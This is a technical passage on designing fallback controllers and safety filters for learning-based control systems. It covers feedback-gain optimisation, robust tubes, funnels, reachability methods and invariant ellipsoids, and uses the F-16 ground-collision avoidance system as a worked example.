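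$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= K_1 x_1 = K_1 w_0 \\
x_2 &= x_1 + u_1 + w_1 = (1 + K_1)\, w_0 + w_1 \\
u_2 &= K_2 x_2 = K_2 (1 + K_1)\, w_0 + K_2 w_1
\end{aligned}$$

The last line contains the product K₂(1 + K₁), because the second correction acts on whatever the first one left over. Each further step adds another factor. In the worst case both disturbances push the action in the same direction, so the gains keep the actions within their limits only if

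$$|K_1| \le 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |K_2 (1 + K_1)| + |K_2| \le 3.$$

Three pairs of gains show what this does to the set of permitted choices:

| K₁ | K₂ | Largest possible size of u₂ | Within the limit of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 3 | yes |
| −3 | −1 | 3 | yes |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | no |

The pair (−2, −2) lies halfway between the other two, yet it breaks the limit. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the set of permitted pairs is not convex. A solver that keeps improving its solution ends up at the best one if the problem is convex, but otherwise it can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, or fail to find a permitted one.

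Fixing the gains removes the products. If both gains are −1, each correction cancels the previous disturbance exactly. The system then stays within 1 of its planned position, and the corrections use at most 1 of the 3 units of action. So after the first step, the solver can choose any planned action between −2 and 2, which is a simple linear limit.

The machines that Koller and colleagues study have several state variables and nonlinear dynamics, but the gains multiply in the same way. They predict an ellipsoid at each step, whose size and shape a matrix Q_t describes. The calculation of the next ellipsoid contains the term

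$$(A + B K_t)\, Q_t\, (A + B K_t)^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where A and B describe how the present state and action affect the next state. Since Q_t already depends on all the earlier gains, each step multiplies them by a new one.

### Correcting for past disturbances instead

For linear systems there is a way to optimise the feedback without these products. The controller measures every state and knows its own actions, so it can work out each disturbance once it has happened. In the example, w₀ = x₁ − x₀ − u₀. Goulart and Kerrigan therefore let each action depend on the past disturbances:

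$$u_i = v_i + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} M_{i,j}\, w_j$$

Here v_i is the planned action and M_{i,j} sets how strongly action i responds to disturbance j. In the example v_i is zero, and the limits become

$$|M_{1,0}| \le 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |M_{2,0}| + |M_{2,1}| \le 3.$$

The products are gone and the set is convex. The gains (−1, −3) correspond to the M values (−1, 0, −3), and the gains (−3, −1) to (−3, 2, −1). Their midpoint is (−2, 1, −2), for which u₂ never exceeds 3, so this policy is permitted even though the gains (−2, −2) were not. In terms of states, its last action is u₂ = −2x₂ − x₁, so the controller has to remember x₁ as well as measure x₂.

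Goulart and Kerrigan prove that this works for linear systems in general. Any policy that responds linearly to present and past states can be rewritten as one that responds to past disturbances and produces the same actions, and vice versa. The two kinds of policy can therefore keep the system within its limits from exactly the same starting states. Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski treat the method more fully in *Optimization over state feedback policies for robust control with constraints* (2006).

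Choosing the gains online makes the optimization problem larger. A plan of N steps has N(N − 1)/2 of these M terms, or 45 for ten steps and 190 for twenty. Goulart, Kerrigan and Ralph note in *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints* that the time per iteration of a standard solver grows with the sixth power of N, so doubling the length of the plan multiplies it by 64. They propose a faster technique for this reason. Choosing gains online can also complicate the constraints. If disturbances are random and the controller has to respect a limit with a certain probability, fixed gains lead to linear constraints, according to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Systems Using Optimal Covariance Steering* (2019). Gains chosen online lead to second-order cone constraints, which are still convex.

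Engineers can't always save effort by simplifying the policy. If they limit how much history the controller uses, for example, the two forms are generally no longer equivalent. The method also relies on linear dynamics and on disturbances whose possible size doesn't depend on what the machine does. Neither assumption holds in Koller and colleagues' setting, where the dynamics are nonlinear and the model is less certain in states and actions for which it has little data. The choice of gains therefore changes the size of the errors that the gains are supposed to correct.

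Fixed gains also have drawbacks. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) notes that designs with a fixed gain often work from fewer starting states, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) points out that it is not always obvious beforehand which gain will restrict the machine least. Both papers choose the feedback online, in terms of past disturbances. Smith (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, instead optimises the response to past disturbances before the system runs and then keeps it fixed, which saves computation later. Fixing the gains is therefore a way to save computing time for linear systems, but it is harder to avoid for nonlinear systems with a learned model.

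### An environment that does not change

From the learner's side, the filter is part of the environment. The learner proposes an action a_k, and what happens next depends on the filter's response as well as on the machine:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x_k, a_k), w_k)$$

If the fallback changes, the filter can respond differently to the same proposal in the same state. Suppose a car is 33 m from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and the learner proposes to hold that speed for half a second, which would bring the car to 23 m from the wall. If the fallback brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, so a shielding filter brakes at once. If the fallback brakes at 10 m/s², the car needs only 20 m, so the filter allows the action. A learner that had tried this under the weaker fallback would have recorded that proposing to hold its speed slows the car, which would be wrong after the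 change. Proofs about what a learner can achieve behind a filter may also depend on the filter staying the same.

A filter's behaviour can change even when its fallback is fixed. Gatekeeper's response, for example, depends on the last path it verified as well as the current state, so a learner that sees only the state may find that the same proposal leads to different results. The filter of Koller and colleagues also changes as its model improves, because smaller predicted regions allow more actions. In their experiments on learning a task, they update the model only between episodes, so it stays the same during each one. Engineers could also change a fallback between episodes, although the learner would then have to discount some of its older data.

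### A fixed manoeuvre in service on the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a fallback with a fixed manoeuvre in the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the student pilot over Arizona in 2016. The system protects human pilots and involves no learning algorithm. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an intact aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012), an Air Force article, counts 34 of them between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

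The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now. It compares this path with a profile of the terrain ahead, built from onboard elevation data, and adds a safety buffer. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. The test resembles shielding, except that the system holds the manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

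Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an automatic recovery must not start too early. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured the time left at each moment before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the pilots' choices to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A system that acts with less time than that remaining counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Acting this late requires a forceful manoeuvre. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) concludes that the recovery should use the largest command allowed and bring the aircraft just to the edge of the buffer.

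The designers chose a prescribed manoeuvre, rather than having the computer work out the best escape for each situation, because they could verify it in advance, it needed less computation in flight, and pilots could easily understand it. Rolling upright and pulling up is also what pilots learn to do in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system much more favourably. Fabara reports that the system carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project. That many repetitions test a single manoeuvre more thoroughly than they would test a planner that might invent a different escape each time.

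Fixing the manoeuvre also fixes the lowest height from which the aircraft can recover. Suppose an F-16 is in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots with its wings level. At constant speed, it would lose a little over 300 m of height in a 5 g pull-up and a little over 150 m in a 9 g pull-up. The harder pull would save the aircraft at some lower heights, but it would put more strain on the pilot and the airframe. The recovery system's requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

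Pilots can do so, and they can also interrupt a recovery. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. Its guarantee therefore depends on what the pilot does, whereas a guarantee for a learner is supposed to hold whatever the learner does. Pilots also have strong reasons to avoid the ground, while a learner that explores at random may repeatedly propose dangerous actions. The system's record is good evidence that a fixed manoeuvre can work outside the laboratory, but little evidence of how well such a fallback would handle a learner's actions or how it would affect what the learner learns.

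In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, according to Fabara. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated these figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

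These figures include only successes, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Pilots sometimes helped as well. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two rescues over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. It still credits the system with saving their lives, because the system had started both recoveries while they were unconscious.

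## How can a fallback be tuned so that uncertainty spreads less?

The width of a fallback's tube depends on the feedback gain, which sets how strongly the fallback corrects deviations from its planned path, and on the path itself, because disturbances have a larger effect during some manoeuvres than others. Designers can optimise both before the machine runs, and they usually start with the gain. A higher gain tends to narrow the tube, but it uses control effort that the manoeuvre may need.

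### Why predictions swell without feedback

Take a system with one state variable, and let x be its deviation from the planned path:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1$$

Here u is the correction that the fallback adds to its planned action. If a = 1.2, an uncorrected deviation grows by 20 per cent at every step, much as a balanced pole leans further once it starts to fall. A fallback that only replays a list of actions makes no corrections, so u = 0. A fallback with feedback uses u = −Kx, and each step then multiplies the deviation by a − K before the next disturbance arrives. The largest possible deviation r therefore follows the rule

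$$r_{k+1} = |a - K|\, r_k + 0.1, \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (K = 0) | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.364 | 0.537 | 0.744 |
| Feedback with K = 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.194 |

Without feedback, the effect of each disturbance grows for the rest of the manoeuvre, so the bound reaches 2.6 after ten steps and keeps growing. With K = 0.7, feedback halves the effect of the same disturbances at every step, and the bound never exceeds 0.2.

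If K = 1.2, the fallback cancels each deviation in one step, so only the latest disturbance remains and the bound is 0.1. No gain can make the bound smaller, because the fallback cannot correct a disturbance before it happens. With a higher gain, the fallback overshoots. At K = 1.7, it turns every deviation into one half as large on the other side, and the bound is back at 0.2.

### What a narrower tube costs

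The corrections need control effort, and the fallback has to keep enough in reserve for the worst case. This is easiest to see with a = 0.8, a system that settles by itself. In the long run the bound on the deviation and the effort in reserve are

$$r = \frac{0.1}{1 - |a - K|}, \qquad u_{\mathrm{reserve}} = K r.$$

Suppose the actuator can deliver at most 0.1 in either direction, and the state must stay within 0.3 of zero. The plan is to hold the system some distance from zero, which takes a steady action of 0.2 times that distance.

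| Gain K | Bound on the deviation | Effort in reserve | Effort left for the plan | Greatest distance the plan can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Without feedback, the tube is wider than the permitted range, so no plan is safe. The tube is narrowest at K = 0.8, but this leaves the plan only a fifth of the actuator's strength. The system can go furthest with a gain between 0 and 0.8. A designer who minimised only the tube's width would lose almost a third of that distance.

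In an unstable system with a = 1.2, by contrast, raising the gain from 0.7 to 1.2 lowers both the bound, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the reserve, from 0.14 to 0.12. Any deviation that the controller leaves uncorrected grows, so a weak gain requires more effort later.

### Ellipsoids for a learned model

Koller and colleagues carry out the same calculation for systems with several state variables and a partly learned model. They enclose the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q:

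$$E(p, Q) = \{x : (x - p)^{\mathsf{T}} Q^{-1} (x - p) \le 1\}$$

With a single state variable, Q is r². The fallback's action is the planned action k plus the correction K(x − p), so K now includes the minus sign that the scalar example wrote separately. Close to the plan, where A and B give the effects of the state and the action on the next state, the known part of the model turns the shape Q into

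$$Q_{\mathrm{lin}} = (A + BK)\, Q\, (A + BK)^{\mathsf{T}},$$

which corresponds to multiplying r by |a − K|. A suitable gain shrinks the ellipsoid towards its centre.

The model also has errors, and Koller and colleagues add a bound on them for each state variable:

$$e = \beta\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2} L_h\, l^2 + L_g\, l$$

The term βσ is the learned model's own uncertainty at the centre of the ellipsoid. The other two terms allow for the rest of the ellipsoid, where A and B are less accurate and the unknown part of the dynamics may differ from its value at the centre. The constant L_h limits how fast the slope of the known model changes, and L_g limits how fast the unknown part changes. Both terms grow with l, the greatest distance from the centre that the state and the action together can reach:

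$$l = \max_{x \in E(p, Q)} \sqrt{\|x - p\|^2 + \|K(x - p)\|^2}$$

The gain K appears in this formula because stronger corrections move the actions further from the planned one, where the predictions are less reliable. The gain that shrinks the first ellipsoid most can therefore enlarge the error term.

This can matter a great deal if the actuator is weak. Suppose the known model is x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.1u, where x⁺ is the next state, and u is again −Kx. Let βσ be 0.1 and L_g be 0.12. The known model is linear, so L_h is zero and the bound follows the rule

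$$r_{k+1} = |0.8 - 0.1K|\, r_k + 0.1 + 0.12 \sqrt{1 + K^2}\; r_k.$$

In the long run, r is 1.25 without feedback and 0.75 with K = 1.5. With K = 8, which cancels the deviation completely according to the known model, r is 3.1, because the actions vary so much that the error term adds more to r than the feedback removes.

Koller and colleagues enclose the model errors in a second ellipsoid, with shape Q_err, and add the two. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so they use a slightly larger one that contains it:

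$$Q^{+} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) Q_{\mathrm{lin}} + (1 + \lambda)\, Q_{\mathrm{err}}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr} Q_{\mathrm{lin}}}{\operatorname{tr} Q_{\mathrm{err}}}}$$

Every positive λ gives a valid ellipsoid, and this value minimizes the trace of Q⁺ (the sum of its diagonal entries). With one state variable, the formula is exact and reduces to the rule for r. With more than one, each step overestimates the uncertainty somewhat, so long predictions become cautious. In the pendulum experiments, for example, a longer return plan did not always let the learner explore more.

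The filter then checks that every ellipsoid fits inside the constraints. If the constraints on states have the form cᵢᵀx ≤ dᵢ and those on actions the form mⱼᵀu ≤ nⱼ, the checks are

$$c_i^{\mathsf{T}} p + \sqrt{c_i^{\mathsf{T}} Q\, c_i} \le d_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_j^{\mathsf{T}} k + \sqrt{m_j^{\mathsf{T}} K Q K^{\mathsf{T}} m_j} \le n_j.$$

In each check, the first term is the value at the ellipsoid's centre, and the square root is how far the ellipsoid extends towards the limit. Suppose a car may not exceed 25 m/s, and its predicted speed is 22 m/s, give or take 2. The car passes the speed check because 24 is below 25. If the gain is −0.5 per second, the corrections can reach 1 m/s², so the planned braking must stay at least 1 m/s² below the strongest braking available. The last ellipsoid must also lie inside the terminal safe set T.

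These formulas give the size of the tube for a given gain, but not a way to choose the gain. Engineers often use a linear quadratic regulator, the gain that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. Koller and colleagues designed the controller inside T this way. This method doesn't account for the size of the disturbances or the location of the constraints, so it does not minimise the tube directly.

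### The smallest invariant set of a linear system

In tube-based predictive control, a computer plans a path for an imaginary copy of the system without disturbances, and feedback with a fixed gain keeps the real system close to that path. If the dynamics are linear, the deviation changes by the same rule wherever the path goes. A disturbance from i steps ago has passed through the matrix A + BK i times, so the deviations that are possible in the long run form the set

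$$S_K = W \oplus (A + BK) W \oplus (A + BK)^2 W \oplus \cdots$$

where W contains all possible disturbances and ⊕ means that every element of one set is added to every element of the next. S_K is the smallest set that the deviation can never leave, whatever the disturbances do. In the scalar example it is the interval from −r to r. The sum never ends, so engineers usually stop after a finite number of terms and enlarge the result slightly.

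The designer chooses K before the system runs, aiming to make S_K small. The planned path must stay far enough from the constraints to leave room for S_K, and the planned actions must leave room for the corrections.

With several state variables the designer also has to decide which errors matter most. Consider a vehicle with position p and speed v, where gusts change the speed by up to 0.1 per step:

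$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k + w_k$$

The correction u = −p − 2v removes the effect of each gust within two steps. It keeps the position within 0.1 of the plan but can require an effort of 0.3. The gentler correction u = −0.25p − v needs an effort of at most 0.15 but lets the position drift by up to 0.4. With either correction, the speed can be off by 0.2. The stronger correction may be worth the extra effort near a wall, but probably isn't on an open field.

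Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) note in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* that tube-based predictive control is generally limited to linear systems. In a nonlinear system, the same disturbance can have very different effects at different points of a manoeuvre.

### Funnels around nonlinear manoeuvres

Majumdar and Tedrake instead compute a separate tube for each manoeuvre. They call it a funnel. At time t it contains the deviations x̄ for which a polynomial q stays below a threshold ρ:

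$$F(t) = \{\bar{x} : q(t, \bar{x}) \le \rho(t)\}$$

The machine cannot leave the funnel if, at its edge, q always grows more slowly than the threshold:

$$q(t, \bar{x}) = \rho(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \dot{q}(t, \bar{x}, w) < \dot{\rho}(t) \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

For a single state variable this gives a familiar result. Suppose the feedback reduces the deviation at the rate κ, so that its rate of change is −κx̄ + w, and |w| is at most w_max. With q = x̄² and a funnel of half-width r, the condition becomes

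$$\dot{r} > -\kappa r + w_{\max}.$$

The funnel can be narrow only if κ is large, and in the long run its half-width has to be more than w_max/κ.

For each manoeuvre, Majumdar and Tedrake minimise the volume of the funnel, added up over time, for a given set of starting states. To confirm that a funnel is valid, a computer has to verify that certain polynomials are never negative, which is hard in general. Checking whether a polynomial is a sum of squares is much easier, and a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1². Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so this test may reject a valid funnel.

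The algorithm optimises the feedback as well as the shape of the funnel. The problem is not convex because the unknown gains multiply the unknown coefficients of q, so the algorithm holds some unknowns fixed while it improves the others, and then swaps them. It starts from a linear quadratic regulator, and the funnel's volume never increases from one round to the next. The algorithm converges, but not necessarily to the smallest possible funnel.

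The method assumes the disturbances are bounded and polynomials describe the dynamics well enough. In their examples, Majumdar and Tedrake approximate the dynamics with cubic polynomials. They also check the conditions at only 15 moments in each manoeuvre, which saves a lot of computation but, as they acknowledge, does not give an exact guarantee.

One example is a simulated ground vehicle with four state variables, whose speed can vary between 9 and 11 m/s. Each of its 20 manoeuvres had a funnel that took five to ten minutes to compute. The planned steering used at most half of the available range, so that the feedback would not reach its limits immediately. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, each funnel took 20 to 25 minutes. The method was also tested on a small aeroplane that flew between obstacles at about 12 miles per hour.

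When the machine runs, it picks a manoeuvre whose funnel is clear of obstacles, which can differ from the one whose planned path stays furthest from them. In one simulated case, the vehicle could go straight through a narrow gap or swerve around both obstacles. The swerve's planned path had more clearance, but its funnel was wide enough to hit an obstacle, while the funnel for the straight path fitted through the gap. Over 100 random courses, the vehicle generally got further before colliding when it planned with funnels than when it picked the manoeuvre with the most clearance. The clearance-based planner also used the original regulator instead of the optimised feedback, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of better planning from that of better gains.

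Majumdar and Tedrake point out that earlier researchers tried to make funnels as large as possible because those funnels, like a recoverable set, ran backwards from a fixed goal.

### A tube that holds for any plan

A funnel library works only for manoeuvres chosen beforehand. FaSTrack, a 2017 method, gives one error bound that holds for every path a simple planner might produce. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) cites it as an example of computing tubes with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid-based analysis that can also find the largest recoverable set.

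The planner treats the machine as something much simpler, such as a point that can move in any direction up to a certain speed. A tracking controller makes the real machine follow this point. Before the machine runs, the designers compute how far apart the two can get if the point moves in the least favourable way. Mathematically, this is a game between the tracking controller, which tries to keep the gap small, and an opponent that controls the plan and the disturbances:

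$$J(r_0) = \min_{\text{tracking controller}} \;\; \max_{\text{plan},\, w} \;\; \max_{t \ge 0} \; \text{gap}(t)$$

r₀ is the machine's initial state relative to the plan. The smallest value of J is the error bound, and the planner keeps at least that far from every obstacle. The solution also gives the best correction for each relative state. The machine can look up these corrections in a table, so the controller is not restricted to a fixed gain.

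The best response to such an opponent may be to deliberately keep some distance from the planned point. Suppose the point moves along a line at 1 m/s and can reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate by at most 1 m/s². If the robot is exactly at the point when the point reverses, it needs two seconds to match the new velocity and ends up 2 m away. If it had been following 1 m behind, it would end up 1 m away on the other side, so the gap would never exceed 1 m.

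The game assumes known dynamics and known limits on the plan's speed and on the disturbances. Its bound covers the worst plan the simple model allows, so it may be much wider than necessary if the real planner never turns around abruptly. The grid also limits how large the system can be. Majumdar and Tedrake put the limit for this kind of analysis at about five or six state variables, unless the system has special structure, such as parts that can be treated separately.

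### Precomputed sets for a learner's plans

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies precomputed tubes to reinforcement learning. The learner chooses the parameters of a short plan, such as the speed to reach, rather than an action at every instant, and a tracking controller carries out the plan. Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, so each one contains its own fallback.

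Before learning starts, the method computes two kinds of sets: where the plans go for every choice of parameters, and how far tracking errors can move the robot's body from the plan. While the robot runs, the safety layer adds the two, selects the part for the learner's chosen parameters and checks whether it overlaps an obstacle. If it does, the layer tries other parameters and uses the safe ones closest to the learner's choice. If it finds none in time, the robot continues its previous plan, which ends with braking.

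Shao and colleagues tighten the sets without optimising the tracking gains. They divide the possible starting speeds and states into small ranges, with separate sets for each. They also draw the smallest possible box around the robot's body and its error together, while an earlier method allowed for every orientation of the body at once.

They estimate the error sets by simulating the extreme combinations of starting state and plan parameters. For a simple actuator, they prove that the tracking error is proportional to the planned change in velocity, so the worst case is at an extreme. For a whole car or drone, they assume that the worst case is at an extreme, and their safety theorem holds only if the error sets contain every error. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

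They tested the method in simulation on a cart-pole with four state variables, a car with five and a quadrotor with 12. After training, the protected car reached its goal in all 500 test runs without a collision, while an unprotected learner crashed in 17.6 per cent of its runs. The quadrotor had to fly through a tunnel with randomly placed obstacles. The protected learner never crashed but stopped safely before the goal in 16.6 per cent of runs, while the unprotected one crashed every time. Safety checks averaged 0.06 seconds for the car and 0.22 for the quadrotor, well within the one or two seconds available for each plan. The obstacles did not move, and the simulated robots followed the same model used to compute the sets.

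Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute forward reachable sets from recorded movements of the robot, without such a model. They need a limit on the noise and another on how sharply the robot's response can change between similar states and actions. Estimating the second limit takes many more samples as the number of dimensions grows. They also assume that the robot can brake to a stop within a known number of steps. Their method measures how far uncertainty spreads but does not adjust the feedback to reduce it.

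### Optimising the path, feedback and tube together

Fang and Chou warn that fixing the feedback beforehand can make the tubes overly conservative. They use system level synthesis, which chooses the planned path, the feedback and the tube at the same time. It builds on the disturbance feedback of Goulart and colleagues, in which each action responds to past disturbances, and also keeps track of the effect on the states:

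$$x_k = z_k + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \Phi^x_{k,j} w_j, \qquad u_k = v_k + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \Phi^u_{k,j} w_j$$

Here z_k and v_k are the planned state and action. The matrices Φˣ and Φᵘ give the effect of the disturbance at step j on the state and the action at step k. For linear dynamics, each effect follows from the one before:

$$\Phi^x_{k+1,j} = A_k \Phi^x_{k,j} + B_k \Phi^u_{k,j}$$

In the scalar example with a = 1.2 and K = 0.7, a disturbance has an effect of 1 on the next state, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The half-width of the tube is 0.1 times the sum of these effects. With system level synthesis the solver can choose a different correction at every step instead of using the same gain throughout. A constraint cᵀx ≤ d becomes

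$$c^{\mathsf{T}} z_k + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \left\| c^{\mathsf{T}} \Phi^x_{k,j} \right\| \le d,$$

where the sum is the distance that the plan must keep from the limit.

If the dynamics are linear, this problem is convex. On a nonlinear machine, A and B depend on the path, so Fang and Chou's solver alternates between improving the path for the current tube and improving the feedback along the new path. When improving the feedback, it gives more weight to constraints that restrict the path. The feedback then narrows the tube mainly where the machine passes close to an obstacle and puts less effort into corrections that would not help.

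The main obstacle has been computing time. An earlier solver took 189 seconds to compute a plan of 1,000 steps for a simulated car. Fang and Chou's solver, which runs on a graphics processor, takes 0.8 seconds, though the difference is negligible for plans of ten steps. They used it to steer a simulated humanoid robot with 75 state variables around an obstacle, and to control a real four-legged robot with 61 state variables, updating its actions 50 times a second. In simulations of a quadrotor with six state variables, ordinary predictive control hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs, while the version with tubes never did. The sample is small, and a controller that failed in 5 per cent of random runs would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 31.

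Fang and Chou leave out the error from treating the dynamics as linear near the path, although they note that the solver could include it, which would widen the tubes. On the real robot, the solver also improves its solution only once per control step. They let the size of the disturbances depend on the state but not on the action, so their tubes leave out the extra model error that strong corrections add to the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues.

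Other recent work fills some of these gaps. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) also optimises the feedback while the machine runs, but encloses the reachable states of the nonlinear system itself. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies system level synthesis to a learned model whose state compresses the machine's observations. It treats the model's prediction errors as a disturbance of calibrated size, and its safety guarantee is probabilistic.

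Fang and Chou's results suggest that computing time is now much less of a reason to fix the gains beforehand, at least when engineers know the dynamics well. A fallback would still need a terminal safe set T and a verified controller inside it, because these tubes cover only a limited number of steps.

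## How can a fallback be designed to recover from more states?

A fallback recovers from more states if its terminal safe set T is larger or if it reaches T sooner. For linear systems, engineers can find a good controller and a large T in one calculation. For nonlinear systems, they must choose between exact methods that handle only a few state variables and approximate methods that handle more. They can also give the filter several fallbacks.

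A simple example for comparing the methods is a cart that has to stay within 1 m of the middle of a track and can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² in either direction. Its state consists of its position p and speed v. It can avoid the end of the track if its stopping distance v²/2 is no longer than the track ahead. The states that meet this condition make up the largest recoverable set V, which has an area of 5.33 on a chart of position against speed.

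### Linear systems: finding the gain and the ellipsoid together

The Simplex architecture has long used a method associated with Danbing Seto and Lui Sha. The method approximates the machine with linear dynamics and searches simultaneously for a feedback gain and an ellipsoid of recoverable states, as Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues explain in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). Engineers have used it for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16.

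Let the dynamics be ẋ = Ax + Bu and the fallback u = Kx. The ellipsoid contains the states with xᵀPx ≤ 1. Its size is easier to express with the inverse matrix Q = P⁻¹, because a larger Q means a larger ellipsoid. Suppose the constraints on the state have the form aⱼᵀx ≤ 1 and actuator i can deliver at most ūᵢ. In a standard form, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{Q \succ 0,\; Y} \quad & \log \det Q \\
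\text{subject to} \quad & AQ + QA^{\mathsf{T}} + BY + Y^{\mathsf{T}}B^{\mathsf{T}} \preceq 0, \\
& a_j^{\mathsf{T}} Q\, a_j \le 1 \quad \text{for every } j, \\
& \begin{bmatrix} \bar{u}_i^2 & Y_i \\ Y_i^{\mathsf{T}} & Q \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective grows with the ellipsoid's volume. Here, ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues, and ⪰ 0 means that it has no negative ones. The first condition prevents xᵀPx from increasing, so the machine cannot leave the ellipsoid. The second keeps the ellipsoid inside the constraint set. The third keeps the fallback's commands within the actuators' limits everywhere in the ellipsoid.

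The unknown Y replaces the product KQ in the first condition, which would otherwise make the problem nonconvex because K and Q are both unknown. Every condition is then a linear matrix inequality, meaning that the unknowns enter the matrices linearly, so a solver can reliably find the best ellipsoid and recover the gain as K = YQ⁻¹. The substitution works because the same gain and ellipsoid are used at every step, whereas the gains along a planned path can change from step to step.

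For the cart, the best fallback of this kind is u = −0.87p − 0.66v. Its ellipse has an area of 3.90 and covers 73 per cent of V. If the designer instead starts by fixing the stronger gain in u = −2p − 2v, the largest ellipse that meets the conditions covers only 29 per cent of V. The stronger gain corrects errors more forcefully, but its commands reach the actuator's limit much closer to the middle of the track.

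Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, choose the gain first and then solve the problem for Q alone. To protect a quadrotor against malicious software, they regularly restart its software from a clean copy. After each restart, a safety controller brings the simulated quadrotor into an inner ellipsoid one tenth as wide as the safe ellipsoid. In their model with 12 state variables, it then takes untrusted software at least 0.37 seconds to drive the quadrotor out of the safe ellipsoid, and the next restart takes up 0.1 seconds of that time. To get even this much time, they had to limit the untrusted software to less than a tenth of the normal torque. They therefore advise making the safe ellipsoid as large as possible.

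### Adding a deadline for recovery

An invariant ellipsoid keeps the machine safe, but the machine may take a long time to return to normal operation. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete events, such as a computer that switches between controllers. They linearise the dynamics around an equilibrium and require xᵀPx to shrink by at least a fraction α at every time step. In discrete time, with the same substitution as before, the condition is

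$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & AQ + BY \\ (AQ + BY)^{\mathsf{T}} & (1 - \alpha)\, Q \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

They calculate the smallest permitted α from the deadline. Suppose the fallback has N steps to bring the machine from the edge of the safe region into the region where the main controller normally works. If r_out is the greatest distance from the equilibrium to the edge of the safe region, and r_in the smallest distance to the edge of the normal one, then

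$$\alpha_{\min} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{in}}}{r_{\mathrm{out}}}\right)^{2/N}.$$

If r_out is four times r_in, xᵀPx has to shrink by 5.4 per cent per step to meet a deadline of 50 steps, and by 13 per cent per step to meet a deadline of 20. The formula assumes that xᵀPx is proportional to the squared distance to the equilibrium. This is exact only if the ellipsoid is a sphere, so a machine with an elongated ellipsoid could miss the deadline.

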